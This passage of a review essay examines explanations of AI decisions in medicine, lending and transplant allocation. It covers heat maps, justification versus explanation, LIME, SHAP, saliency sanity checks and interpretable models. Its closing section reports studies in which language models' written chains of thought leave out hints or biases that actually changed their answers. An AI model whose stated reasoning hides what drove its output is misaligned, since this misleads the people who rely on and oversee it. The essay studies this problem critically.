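They propose that explanations can justify a patient's trust in the physician and the system together. In their example, a dermatologist disagrees with a system about a skin lesion but hesitates to overrule it because it is more accurate on average than dermatologists with similar experience. A heat map then shows that the system relied mostly on pixels far from the lesion, so the dermatologist ignores its output. The explanation makes the physician and system more reliable together, even though the system itself has not improved, and patients may therefore have reason to trust doctors who use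 AI partly because those doctors do not trust it completely.

This seems right about what heat maps can do, but the argument about monitoring is too general. An informative explanation can show a clinician where to check. In the first row of the table, 240 of the 1,000 outputs lack a good explanation, and these include 160 of the 200 errors. A clinician who reads every explanation but fully checks only those 240 outputs can catch 80% of the errors with about a quarter of the full checks. If reading an explanation takes much less time than a full check, this justifiably reduces total monitoring.

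The saving depends on the likelihood ratio. In the second row, 160 outputs lack a good explanation, and checking them catches 80 of the 200 errors. In the third row, checking the 100 outputs that lack one catches 20 errors, no better than checking 100 at random. Even in the best case, 40 errors come with good explanations, and clinicians are unlikely to look for them. Ferrario and Loi's conclusion therefore holds for any system whose explanations have not passed a test of this kind, because without such a test a clinician does not know which row applies.

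### Licences, liability and cross-examination

Several institutions and practices make it less likely that a doctor will give a good explanation for a wrong decision. AI has at most partial equivalents of these safeguards.

Licensing covers a person's competence across many tasks, including recognising when to refer a patient to someone else. Examiners test this over years of supervised practice. A developer usually tests a program on a narrower task, and an update can change the program's behaviour. Ross lists several organisations working on standards for AI, but leaves open what successful certification would look like.

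Doctors have a reason not to invent explanations, since they may be sued or lose their licence if they do. A program can't be penalised in this way. Its developer can, but this helps only if the developer is liable for explanations as well as outputs. A company that has to pay for wrong diagnoses but not for misleading heat maps has a reason to improve only the diagnoses.

Radiologists can understand each other's explanations because they share training. When a radiologist calls a white patch "consolidation", meaning that fluid or other material has filled the air spaces, a colleague knows what to look for and what else might cause it. A coloured region on a heat map has no such agreed meaning. Truong and colleagues expect AI systems to have more trouble than people finding concepts they share with a listener, because the systems represent knowledge differently.

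Cross-examination can expose an expert whose explanation is superficial. US courts also screen scientific testimony before a jury hears it. Under a 1993 Supreme Court decision that Goldman discusses, judges may consider whether other scientists have reviewed the evidence and whether the field generally accepts it. In a hospital, a colleague can challenge a radiologist's diagnosis by asking whether they considered heart failure. Nobody can question a heat map this way. A language model will answer the question, but its answer may have nothing to do with how the system reached the original output. Truong and colleagues warn that convincing but spurious explanations may lead people to demand fewer explanations in future.

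In one respect, AI is easier to examine than a person. A developer can rerun a program on an altered film, as in the corner-marker test, whereas a radiologist who sees a film twice may remember it. The developer can also collect the program's explanations for thousands of films with known diagnoses and measure how often a good explanation accompanies a wrong output. A hospital rarely has that figure for its doctors' explanations, but it could have it for the program's if the measurement were made on its own patients.

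## The view that AI decisions need justifying reasons, not explanations

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that people subject to automated decisions have a claim to a justification rather than an explanation, and that an opaque model deserves trust if it is reliable and someone can justify what it does. For example, a patient who asks why they were ranked low for a transplant may not care how the software calculated the ranking, as long as someone can show them that it is fair. Babic and Cohen had helped write the 2021 *Science* article that criticised post-hoc explanations for giving "ersatz understanding", and the newer work proposes justification as the alternative.

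### Reasons that nobody acted on

In their view, a post-hoc explanation is meant to give a motivating reason but doesn't. Methods such as LIME and SHAP, which approximate an opaque model around a single case, show one way the inputs could have led to the output, so an applicant who is refused a loan still doesn't learn what drove the refusal. The approximation isn't a normative reason either, because the technique doesn't track moral considerations. A justification is meant to give only normative reasons, so people can supply one without knowing what happened inside the model. Peters is more hopeful about the existing tools and argues, against the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, that explainable AI can provide public reasons that justify an opaque system's outputs.

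Babic and colleagues illustrate the gap between explaining a decision and justifying it with John, who fears he has caught a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because the donation service will test it and tell him the result. His reason fully explains what he did, and his plan would work, but donating puts other people at risk when his own doctor could have tested him. They also imagine a transparent algorithm for allocating organs. It weighs all the right factors and then lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car, so anyone who understood it would trust it less.

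The main comparison for this view is with an American appeal court. The appeal judge takes the facts as the trial court found them, does not substitute her own view of whether a witness was credible, and asks whether the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion are sound. Several different lines of reasoning might support the same result. She may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, favours the police, but that suspicion doesn't matter legally.

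The comparison with a trial judge is of limited help because the judge wrote the opinion, whereas someone else has to supply reasons for an opaque model's output afterwards. Since the Supreme Court's *Chenery* decision in 1943, American courts have generally refused to uphold a government agency's decision on grounds that the agency did not rely on at the time. Babic and colleagues grant that evidence of a bribe would be relevant on appeal. A bribe matters because it suggests that the judge would have ruled the same way whatever the law required. If race drove a model's output, that would matter for much the same reason, even if someone later found good reasons for the output.

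### Tom's place in the kidney queue

Tom needs a kidney, and an algorithm has put him low in the queue. To decide whether his place is justified, Babic and colleagues would first compare drawbacks and benefits: how badly each patient needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how many years of good health it would bring. They would then consider limits that people may want to keep regardless of the consequences, such as never taking race or religion into account.

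In an extreme version of the case, the queue holds 50 Black patients in their twenties who are otherwise healthy and 50 White patients in their fifties who are in poor health. The White patients fill the first 50 places, and Tom, who is Black, is 57th. This seems hard to justify. The hospital could argue that it drew lots, since a fair procedure can sometimes justify an unequal result. Babic and colleagues think a lottery might be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency, but not normally for organs.

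Tom could better answer that defence by asking for proof that a lottery took place, since a fair lottery would put all the White patients ahead of all the Black ones only about once in 10²⁹ draws. He would then be asking what caused his ranking. A procedure can justify an outcome only if somebody used it, so this kind of justification needs at least some explanation.

Their example of a flu outbreak shows the same dependence. Clinicians treat the sickest patients first, and Black patients are four times as likely to be refused treatment. The rule may stand if the White patients really are sicker, but it may not if the tests more often miss serious illness in Black patients. Babic and colleagues agree that the verdict depends on why the imbalance arose. But the relevant causal facts concern the tests and the patients, and people can investigate both without examining the model's inner workings.

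### Why people should write the justification

Software generates post-hoc explanations automatically, but Babic and colleagues want justification to remain a human task. Data can show how many years of life each ranking would save, but not how to weigh those years against giving every patient an equal chance. A model trained on what most people think is right might still be wrong, because a majority can be wrong. Slavery, for example, was wrong however many people supported it. The Moral Machine project took this majority approach, collecting the public's choices about whom a self-driving car should save. Babic and colleagues would use public opinion only as one input to "reflective equilibrium", a process in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit.

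This argument doesn't show that the task should be left to people, because people can't derive values from data either. An ethics committee starts from values its members already hold, as a trained model would. A better reason to leave the task to people is that someone must be answerable for the result. Babic and colleagues also say that the people responsible for an unjustified algorithmic decision deserve blame, and that point would hold even if models became good at moral reasoning.

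Proponents of this view do not expect a justification for every decision, because justifications take people time to write. Nobody needs one for each trade that a trading algorithm makes, but someone denied scarce medical care may have a right to one. For cases in between, institutions could provide one on request. Proponents argue that stating reasons gives others something to challenge, gives society a chance to stop and think, and shows respect for the person refused, even if the result stands. They admit that institutions could also use justifications merely to placate people.

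### A second model that argues for the first

Muralidharan and Savulescu would automate part of this task. *Three observations about justifying AI*, a 2022 paper by Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu, described a two-part medical AI whose first part was an accurate but opaque algorithm. The later version, which they call Justifiable AI, is still hypothetical. In this version, the opaque model recommends a treatment, and a second model, trained on medicine, moral philosophy and other relevant subjects, writes an argument that the recommendation is correct. The argument need not describe how the first model reached its output.

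On this view, a justification for an AI decision should cite the decision's "correct-making features", the facts that make it correct if it is correct. For a treatment, these include its fit with the patient's priorities, the evidence for its expected effects, and perhaps its fairness to other patients. Algorithms mostly work from proxies that correlate with such facts, so a transparent algorithm would reveal only the proxies. A good track record doesn't reveal the facts either. For example, a prisoner who is refused parole wants to hear why they are still dangerous, not just that the psychiatrist usually predicts reoffending correctly.

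The main example is Dave, who has late-stage cancer and a few months to live. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years, but would probably cause nausea, mouth ulcers and loss of appetite. Dave comes from a culture centred on food and sees little point in living if he cannot enjoy food with his community. His physician, Susan, favours chemotherapy. The AI recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnicity. If Susan learned only that the AI had relied on his ethnicity, she and Dave might reject the right recommendation. She could recheck her own reasoning and still not notice that she had overlooked how much food matters to him. She could learn this from an argument generated by the second model.

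The example works because Dave can confirm the reason. If the second model had only inferred his love of food from his ethnicity, and he didn't care much about food, the argument would fail as soon as Susan asked him. But learning that ethnicity played a role might also have led her to ask. A true cause can start a useful inquiry even when it is a poor reason. Lim and colleagues likewise value transparency because it lets doctors assess a model's reasons critically, as they might another person's, and revise their own judgements. The second model's advantage is that Susan would not have to find the reason herself.

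Muralidharan and Savulescu take a real example of a proxy from a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues. A health system used an algorithm to decide which patients should get extra resources, and the algorithm used expected medical costs as a measure of need. At the same level of cost, Black patients had more disease, so the algorithm underestimated their need. Muralidharan and Savulescu point out that knowing about the proxy does not settle whether need is the right criterion. They suggest that if the health system ought to allocate resources by expected benefit instead, cost might be an unbiased proxy, since Black patients use less care for the same burden of disease.

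That suggestion is doubtful, because patients who have trouble getting care may use less of it and could still benefit from it. The general point stands, since a health system can't learn what to aim for from a description of an algorithm. But the case is good evidence for transparency about what an algorithm predicts. Once the researchers knew that this one predicted cost, they could compare cost with illness and find the bias. If a second model had written a sensible argument for each patient's allocation, those arguments could have hidden the bias.

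### Comparing reasons with the system

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, want to know the reasons a system actually relied on. They start from moral responsibility. In their example, Herbert, a human resources manager, rejects April, a Black applicant, on the recommendation of an accredited hiring system. He doesn't know that the system is biased against Black women. Because he is in no position to know that he is discriminating against April when he rejects her, he isn't responsible for the discrimination, and perhaps nobody is.

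In a second version, Herbert has placed April among his top three candidates, but the system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert can't tell which, so whatever he decides is arbitrary. Baum and colleagues conclude that unexplained advice is pointless when Herbert and the system agree, and leaves him unable to decide responsibly when they disagree. They concede that track records sometimes help, though these are hard to establish in hiring because nobody learns how the rejected candidates would have done.

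A reason-giving explanation would let Herbert find out why he and the system disagree. They may differ on the facts, such as how much work experience April has, or on what the facts count for. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system might treat the bribe as cancelling the value of her degree, while an unscrupulous Herbert treats it as evidence of useful family connections. To compare the system's judgement with his own, he needs to know what it counted for and against her, how much weight it gave each reason, and what it treated as cancelling a reason.

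Baum and colleagues want explanations to give motivating rather than normative reasons because systems make mistakes. An explanation that reports what the system relied on can reveal that it relied on something false or irrelevant, whereas a list of good reasons for the output cannot. They use "motivating reason" loosely, for information that plays a certain role in producing an output, without implying that the system is aware of anything. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues also defend explaining outputs by a system's own practical reasons. They start from the premise that people use AI because it works so well for them.

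It is less certain that anyone can build such explanations. Baum and colleagues accept that a neural network may contain no reasoning process, or one that people could not follow. They propose building a simpler model that behaves like the original on similar cases and to which people can properly attribute reasons. This model is close to the kind of approximation that Babic and colleagues reject, and it would give Herbert the system's reasons only if it captured what influenced the original. Still, the two proposals serve different needs, because Dave needs good reasons for a treatment, while April needs someone to find out whether her race counted against her.

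### When an argument should outweigh a better record

Suppose system A is right 99% of the time but gives no reasons, while system B is right 80% of the time and gives an argument for each answer. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that a user should not always follow A when the two disagree, because B's argument may identify a fact that shows A is wrong in that case.

If the systems answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions and make their errors independently, A alone is right on 1,980 and B alone on 80. A is then right in about 96% of their disagreements, or odds of about 25 to 1. By the likelihood ratio introduced earlier, the user should side with B only if B's argument is at least about 25 times more likely to look sound when B is right than when B is wrong. If 90% of B's right answers come with sound-looking arguments, no more than about 3.6% of its wrong answers can come with them. With a ratio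 of 4.5, the best in the earlier table, A would still be right in about 85% of the disagreements where B's argument looks sound.

A hospital could test whether B meets this standard by having clinicians judge its arguments on questions with known answers. Even if the clinicians rejected every argument for a wrong answer, they would need to see about 80 wrong answers to be 95% confident that fewer than 3.6% of B's wrong answers would convince them. B gives that many wrong answers in about 400 questions, so the test is feasible. But the clinicians would also need to test B on questions where it disagrees with A, because the questions A gets wrong are probably hard. If B is right on only half of the questions A gets wrong, the odds against B in a disagreement rise to 39 to 1.

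The user doesn't need such a study if they can check B's reason directly. Suppose A recommends penicillin, and B advises against it because the patient has had a severe allergic reaction to it. Once the patient and the notes confirm the reaction, that is reason enough to avoid penicillin, and B's 80% record hardly matters. Muralidharan and Savulescu are right about arguments like this one. But when the user can judge an argument only by how well it reads, the 25-to-1 standard applies, and few users will have grounds to think B meets it.

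The user may also have reason to act on B's answer while still thinking that A is probably right. Suppose the chance of pneumonia was 50% before either system gave an answer, and each system is as accurate for patients with pneumonia as for those without it. If only B reports pneumonia, the chance falls to about 4%. If treatment is worthwhile above 20%, as in the chest X-ray case, B's argument needs a likelihood ratio of only about 6 to justify treating.

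### Convincing arguments for wrong answers

Muralidharan and Savulescu accept that a second model could persuade people to follow a wrong recommendation. They reply that a real justification is still valid even if people are bad at recognising one, and that developers should make the first model reliable as well. They also think it is easier to spot errors in other people's arguments than to produce sound arguments oneself, which is why journals use peer review. They expect the second model to make more mistakes when it defends a wrong output, because such a defence must contain some error of fact or reasoning.

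However, the error may be an omission. An argument that a patient has pneumonia could include a white patch on the chest X-ray, a fever and a raised white blood cell count, all real, but omit the heart failure that caused the patch. A cardiologist might notice the omission, but a reader who checked only the stated facts would find nothing wrong.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"*, tested something close to this in a single language model. They borrowed a practice often used in legal and military writing, stating the conclusion first and defending it afterwards. They instructed the model to state its answer, list two or three facts from the text, explain how these support the answer, and then restate it. Because the written justification comes after the model first states its answer, it cannot have produced that answer.

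They tested four open-weight models, each with 12 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,618 yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, consumer contracts, hearsay evidence and financial news. Averaged across the four tasks, accuracy was 83.9% with the new format, 80.9% when the models gave only an answer, and 78.6% when they reasoned step by step first. Accuracy varied widely between tasks. The models were right on 96.1% of the contract questions but only 54.5% of the hearsay questions, which is little better than guessing.

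Qian and colleagues measured the justifications with six pattern-matching scores. One checks whether the answer appears in the first and last 200 characters, and others count technical terms or phrases such as "based on". Across 90,608 outputs from all the methods they compared, each score correlated weakly to moderately with correctness (0.20 to 0.42). They group three of the scores under "faithfulness", but these measure how evidence is worded, not whether the justification matches what produced the answer. They acknowledge that an output can score well on all six and still contain false statements.

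The instructions about layout also affected accuracy more than those about evidence. Removing the instructions about using evidence and technical terms lowered accuracy to 79.6%, while removing those about stating and separating the answer lowered it to 51.0%. On the financial task, the second change lowered accuracy to 35.1%, which is worse than a coin toss. The same models did well when they gave only an answer, so part of the drop may come from the scoring software failing to recognise answers in untidy text.

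The experiment did not measure how often readers found justifications of wrong answers convincing, which is the most important figure for choosing between A and B. The format calls for a clear conclusion and specific facts whether the answer is right or wrong, so these features can do little to help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Qian and colleagues warn that structured justifications may make incorrect answers more convincing, and they want people to oversee any use of the method.

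### Reasons that do not bind the next decision

An invented reason may justify one decision without giving any guidance about the next. Muralidharan and Savulescu describe Sam, a Black man with a credit score of 680 whose bank refuses him a loan. The second model justifies the refusal by citing his income and a score below 720. Either that threshold or a lower one would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, but the first model generally recommends refusing similar White applicants only if they score below 660. A banker who sees one case at a time would not notice this inconsistency.

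They reply that the bank should audit the justifications for consistency, which does not require knowing how the first model works. An audit would catch the two thresholds. But it might fail if the second model cited income for Sam and a short employment history for another applicant, because those reasons would not conflict. The bank would do better to compare its decisions on similar applicants directly, which it can do without justifications.

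Suppose Sam raises his score to 730 and applies again. The stated reason no longer holds, but the first model may still recommend refusal because of whatever influenced it before. Muralidharan and Savulescu answer that the banker makes the decision and will see that no good reason to refuse remains. That is a fair answer if the banker is willing to overrule the system, since a banker, unlike the model, can feel bound by a standard they have given a customer. But if the bank accepts recommendations automatically, Sam has relied on a standard that nobody is bound to apply.

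### Justified belief without knowledge

Even a doctor with good reason to believe an AI system's output may not know that it is true. In *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) discuss a doctor who relies on an opaque system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. The system is reliable and its prediction is correct, but AI systems can malfunction, the doctor cannot check this prediction, and the stakes are high. They argue that the doctor is therefore lucky to be right, and that luck is incompatible with knowledge. They defend a version of the "safety" condition, under which a person knows something only if their belief could not easily have been false. From the doctor's perspective, the belief could easily have been false, despite the evidence that the system is reliable.

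A reliabilist would reply that a doctor who follows a well-tested system is no luckier than someone who reads the time from a good watch. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the owner of a watch can usually check it against another clock, and less depends on the watch being right. But it is unclear how much the doctor's lack of knowledge matters. As the threshold calculation for pneumonia showed, treatment can be right when the diagnosis is only 50% likely. A doctor who doesn't know whether the cancer will return may still have enough evidence to recommend treatment, provided they tell the patient how uncertain the prediction is.

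Muralidharan and Savulescu think justifiability provides what knowledge requires. It would help if the second model identified something the doctor could verify, such as a feature of the tumour in the pathology report. If the doctor could only follow the argument and find it persuasive, they would be relying on two systems they cannot check.

### When an opaque system is acceptable

Prince and Savulescu share this concern with normative reasons, and in *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?* they ask when a hospital may use an opaque system. They argue that the system must be at least as accurate as doctors, and that the hospital also needs some further reason to use it. Urgency can be one, since emergency staff often have no time to explain treatments. Another is access to care for people in remote areas who would otherwise have none, though these patients should be able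 to request a doctor's review. They count bias against a system and reject any system that is accurate only for a privileged group.

Prince and Savulescu imagine a woman who has had pelvic pain for ten years. An opaque system recommends a treatment that substantially reduces pain in 70% of patients, but nobody can say why it works. Her doctor offers an explainable treatment with a 50% chance of success. They think she may reasonably prefer the second, even though it is less likely to work, because an explanation may itself be a relief after years without answers. They would tell her about both options and let her choose.

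In another example, a system gives a middle-aged woman a 70% chance of a heart attack within three months. Her doctor cannot see how the system arrived at the figure, but recommends treatment because her jaw pain, swollen ankles and wheezing support it. These symptoms are real evidence, which a colleague could assess. The doctor should still consider whether they would have seemed as significant without the prediction, because many patients have a few symptoms that would fit an alarming prediction.

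Prince and Savulescu are more cautious about decisions that depend on values as well as predictions. A patient whom an opaque system ranks low for a liver will probably want the ranking reviewed and will want to know what caused it. They think such decisions call for an explanation, even if the system predicts survival very accurately. This is a stronger demand than the one Babic and colleagues (including Savulescu) make on Tom's behalf, and it fits his case better. He needs good reasons for the rule that ranks patients and evidence that the hospital applied it to him.

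## Do AI explanations report what the system did?

If an opaque system ranks a patient low for a liver transplant, the patient can learn what caused the ranking only from a faithful explanation. For systems that work on tabular data or images, most explanations come from feature attribution methods, which score how much each input influenced the output. Language models can also write their own explanations. Researchers have tested both kinds and often found them unfaithful.

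### LIME, SHAP and saliency maps

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, needs no access to a model's inner workings. The software takes one patient's record, makes many slightly altered copies, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and presents the linear model's coefficients as the explanation.

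Suppose a model assigns a high risk of death to patients whose blood pressure is either very low or very high. LIME will show that a higher reading would reduce the risk for a patient with low pressure but increase it for a patient with high pressure. Each explanation is right for similar patients, but neither holds for all patients. Babic and colleagues explain this geometrically, noting that a straight line can touch a curve at one point but can't follow its whole length.

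SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players. Suppose a model's average output is a 10% risk of death. For one patient, adding only her age would raise the figure to 30%, adding only her blood result would raise it to 20%, and adding both raises it to 60%. The contribution of each input depends on which comes first, so SHAP averages over the possible orders:

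| Order | Points added by age | Points added by blood result |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 20 | 30 |
| Blood result first | 40 | 10 |
| Average (SHAP score) | 30 | 20 |

The two scores, 30 points for age and 20 for the blood result, add up to the 50-point difference between 10% and 60%. On its own, age would add 20 points and the blood result 10. The other 20 appear only when the two occur together, and SHAP splits them equally. Someone who reads "age: 30 points" can't tell that a third of that score depends on the blood result.

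The calculation also does not show that 60% is correct, because SHAP divides up whatever the model outputs. If the model overestimated her risk because the developers had trained it at a hospital with much sicker patients, and patients like her actually died 15% of the time, the scores would still be 30 and 20.

The meaning of "age alone" is also less obvious than it looks, because most models need a value for every input. To leave out the blood result, the software usually fills in results from other patients and averages the outputs. This can create impossible patients, such as an 80-year-old with a positive pregnancy test. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, object that many explanation methods probe models on such cases. Two models that do equally well on real patients may disagree about impossible ones, so those outputs reveal little about how either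 model treats real patients. Freiesleben and König accept such probing for debugging.

Saliency maps, the heat maps in the earlier X-ray examples, come in several kinds. The simplest uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly lighter or darker. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and its scores, like SHAP's, sum to the total change in output. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network, where each value covers a large area of the image, so its maps show soft patches of colour rather than individual pixels. Many heat maps in medical papers are made with Grad-CAM.

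### Maps that hardly change when the model does

A neural network's weights contain everything it has learned, so if a saliency map shows what the network learned, replacing the weights with random numbers should change the map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tried this on several networks, randomising one layer after another from the output back to the input. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images.

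Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals, hardly changed even after the whole network was randomized. The same was true of a method that combined it with Grad-CAM. Maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM alone did change. With Integrated Gradients, whether a pixel counted for or against the output became random almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the bird in the photograph was still visible in the map.

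Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in an image without using the network. Its pictures looked strikingly like some of the maps. A similar map of a chest X-ray would outline the ribs and heart, and a radiologist could easily take it as a sign that the network had used them.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that whether a method passes the sanity check depends partly on the images. The researchers trained two networks on pictures that each contained a digit and a shape, one to identify the digit and the other to identify the shape. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test. Its failure in 2018 is a reason to distrust it on images like the ones used then, but may not carry over to every task.

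Passing the test is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because a map can depend on the network's weights and still misdescribe what the network does with them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier that adds up a separate contribution from each patch of an image. The paper repeats the 2018 test, finds that the maps change a great deal, and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test alone doesn't support that conclusion, but the classifier's design supports it much better, because the map shows the contributions that the model adds up.

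### Comparing heat maps with radiologists

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a set of films as the reference, and three others outlined the same findings as a human benchmark. The researchers left out pneumonia because doctors need clinical information beyond the film to diagnose it. They scored each method by overlap, meaning the area inside both the method's outline and the reference outline divided by the area inside either, and by how often the map's strongest point fell inside the reference outline.

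Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its overlap was on average 26.6% worse than the radiologists', and its strongest point landed in the right place 29.4% less often. Small or intricate findings were the hardest. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% worse than the radiologists' for lung lesions but 56.1% better for consolidation, the white patch that often accompanies pneumonia.

The result for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, is harder to interpret. The program detected them very well (AUC 0.969), but the strongest point on the map fell on the device only about 36% of the time. The program may have relied on something else in films of patients who have such devices, or it may have relied on the device and the map failed to show this. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to know whether the model or the saliency method caused the mismatch.

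The comparison therefore doesn't measure faithfulness directly. If a program relied on the marker in the corner of the film, a perfectly faithful map would highlight the marker and score zero against a radiologist's outline. An unfaithful map that always coloured the lower lungs might score quite well.

Later papers report better agreement, but most of them share this weakness. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Grad-CAM maps had an average overlap of 0.72 with radiologists' outlines on 912 images, and the maps' strongest point was inside the lesion 91% of the time. In *PulmoX-Net*, a paper about a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians rated the plausibility of 100 heat maps at an average of 4.39 out of 5, but all 100 came from films that the program had classified correctly. Without ratings of maps from misclassified films, readers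 can't tell whether an output with a plausible map is more likely to be correct.

Freiesleben and König think that much of the field has fitted its explanations to human intuition in this way. They also doubt benchmarks that have no known right answer. Researchers can create a known answer by deliberately building a fault into a model. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues trained models to rely on artefacts in medical images and other pictures, then checked whether explanations would reveal this to someone who didn't know which artefact to look for. The methods they tested were mostly ineffective at this, especially when the artefact was hard to see, such as a slight blur. This is more worrying for hospitals than poor overlap with a radiologist's outline, because one of the main reasons to use heat maps is to find unsuspected faults.

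### What an attribution score leaves open

Even when the software has computed the scores exactly, a model may use an input that scores zero, and increasing an input with a positive score may not raise the output. People often read the scores as if neither could happen.

When a model has only one input, that input's SHAP score is the model's output for a patient minus its average output. Suppose one model predicts a 20% risk at age 60, which is also its average output, and its prediction rises two points with each year of age. Another model predicts 20% for everyone. For a 60-year-old, age scores zero in both models, although at 65 the predicted risk would be 30% in the first and 20% in the second. A positive score can also mislead. If a model's average output is 10% and it predicts 30% for a 60-year-old, age scores 20 points even if the predicted risk falls with each year after 60.

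*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. The theorem covers methods that are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the average or baseline output, and linear, meaning that when a model's inputs each have a separate effect, the method scores each input as if it were the only one. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. For any two ways a model might behave on inputs close to a patient's, there is a model that behaves each way, and both receive the same score. This holds if the models can be moderately complicated, as neural networks can.

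Someone who reads the score in order to tell the two apart therefore has no guarantee of doing better than a coin toss. Whatever rule they use,

sensitivity ≤ 1 − specificity,

where both figures are for the worst case among the models. In terms of the likelihood ratio, the guaranteed ratio is never above 1.

A worst case may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used the scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but nobody could have known in advance when. On images every method was close to guessing, but the researchers treated single pixels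 as the inputs, so this result is weaker evidence about maps that highlight whole regions.

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. In one of their examples, a watermark covers ten pixels and the model's output can't change faster than a set rate. About 20,000 runs would detect, with no false alarms, over 90% of the models whose output shifts by more than 1% when the watermark changes by 5%. By their formula, testing a single pixel would take only about five runs. Covering the corner marker is a simple case of the same approach, which tests only one change, but usually the one the developer cares about.

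These results are mathematical, so newer software can't overturn them, but they may not apply to a method that drops one of the two properties or assumes more about the model. Freiesleben and König draw the milder conclusion from such failures that SHAP correctly computes the quantity it defines, and that people go wrong when they use that quantity to answer a different question. This is fair to the mathematics, but doctors and loan applicants mostly want an answer to the other question.

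### Interpretable models and what they cost

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) recommends that developers avoid unfaithful explanations by building models that people can follow. The explanation of an interpretable model is the calculation itself, so it is necessarily faithful. An explanation that matches an opaque model on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which those are.

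Rudin also thinks that opaque models are often no more accurate than simple ones. COMPAS, the secret algorithm that informs decisions about pretrial detention, can use more than a hundred items of information. On data from Florida, a model with three rules predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. A defendant could quickly check those rules and object to the use of sex or age.

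*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes a similar case and criticizes most people who use machine learning for not even trying to build an interpretable model. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google replaced the US government's air quality index with a secret model from an outside company. Rudin recounts that the model rated the air good while people were finding ash on their cars.

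Evidence from medicine partly supports the claim about accuracy. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues modeled pneumonia patients' risk of dying, the problem in which researchers had found the misleading rule about asthma. In the 1990s, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86 on a problem of this kind, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard simple model, so choosing the interpretable model meant losing accuracy. Caruana and colleagues used a newer kind of interpretable model, which adds together a separate risk curve for each input and effects for some pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than a random forest's 0.846. Doctors could see the curve for asthma and correct it.

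A hospital working with tables of clinical measurements should not assume that it has to give up accuracy to use an interpretable model. Rudin argues that when many different models fit the data about equally well, as often happens, at least one of them is likely to be simple. This is a reason to search for a simple model, but it doesn't prove that one exists. Babic and colleagues, who also praise interpretable models, note that a simple model of equal accuracy can be hard to find and in some cases may not exist.

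Interpretable models are harder to build for images and text because the individual inputs mean little on their own. Even a short rule about the brightness of one pixel would not help a radiologist. The classifier in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* gives up some accuracy so that the contributions of its image patches add up to its output, but it is interpretable only down to the patch. A radiologist can see how much the lower right lung contributed to the answer, but not why that patch counted as a sign of disease. No comparable design exists for large language models, whose answers depend on billions of weights at once.

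Interpretability also doesn't make a model good. Freiesleben and König quote Rudin and co-authors as saying that interpretability may lead people to distrust a model, which is useful when the distrust is warranted.

### Written reasoning that leaves out the cause

Unlike X-ray classifiers, language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers test whether it is accurate by adding a detail to the question that shouldn't affect the answer, checking whether the answer changes, and then reading the chain of thought to see whether the detail appears there.

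In an early test, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 several example questions in which the right option was always (A), followed by a new question. The models often switched to (A), and biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. The models' written explanations gave reasons for the wrong option based on its merits, and only one of the 426 such explanations that the researchers read mentioned the pattern.

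Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested two of these models by adding hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The reasoning that omitted the hint was usually longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space was not the cause. Further training on getting answers right raised this rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one.

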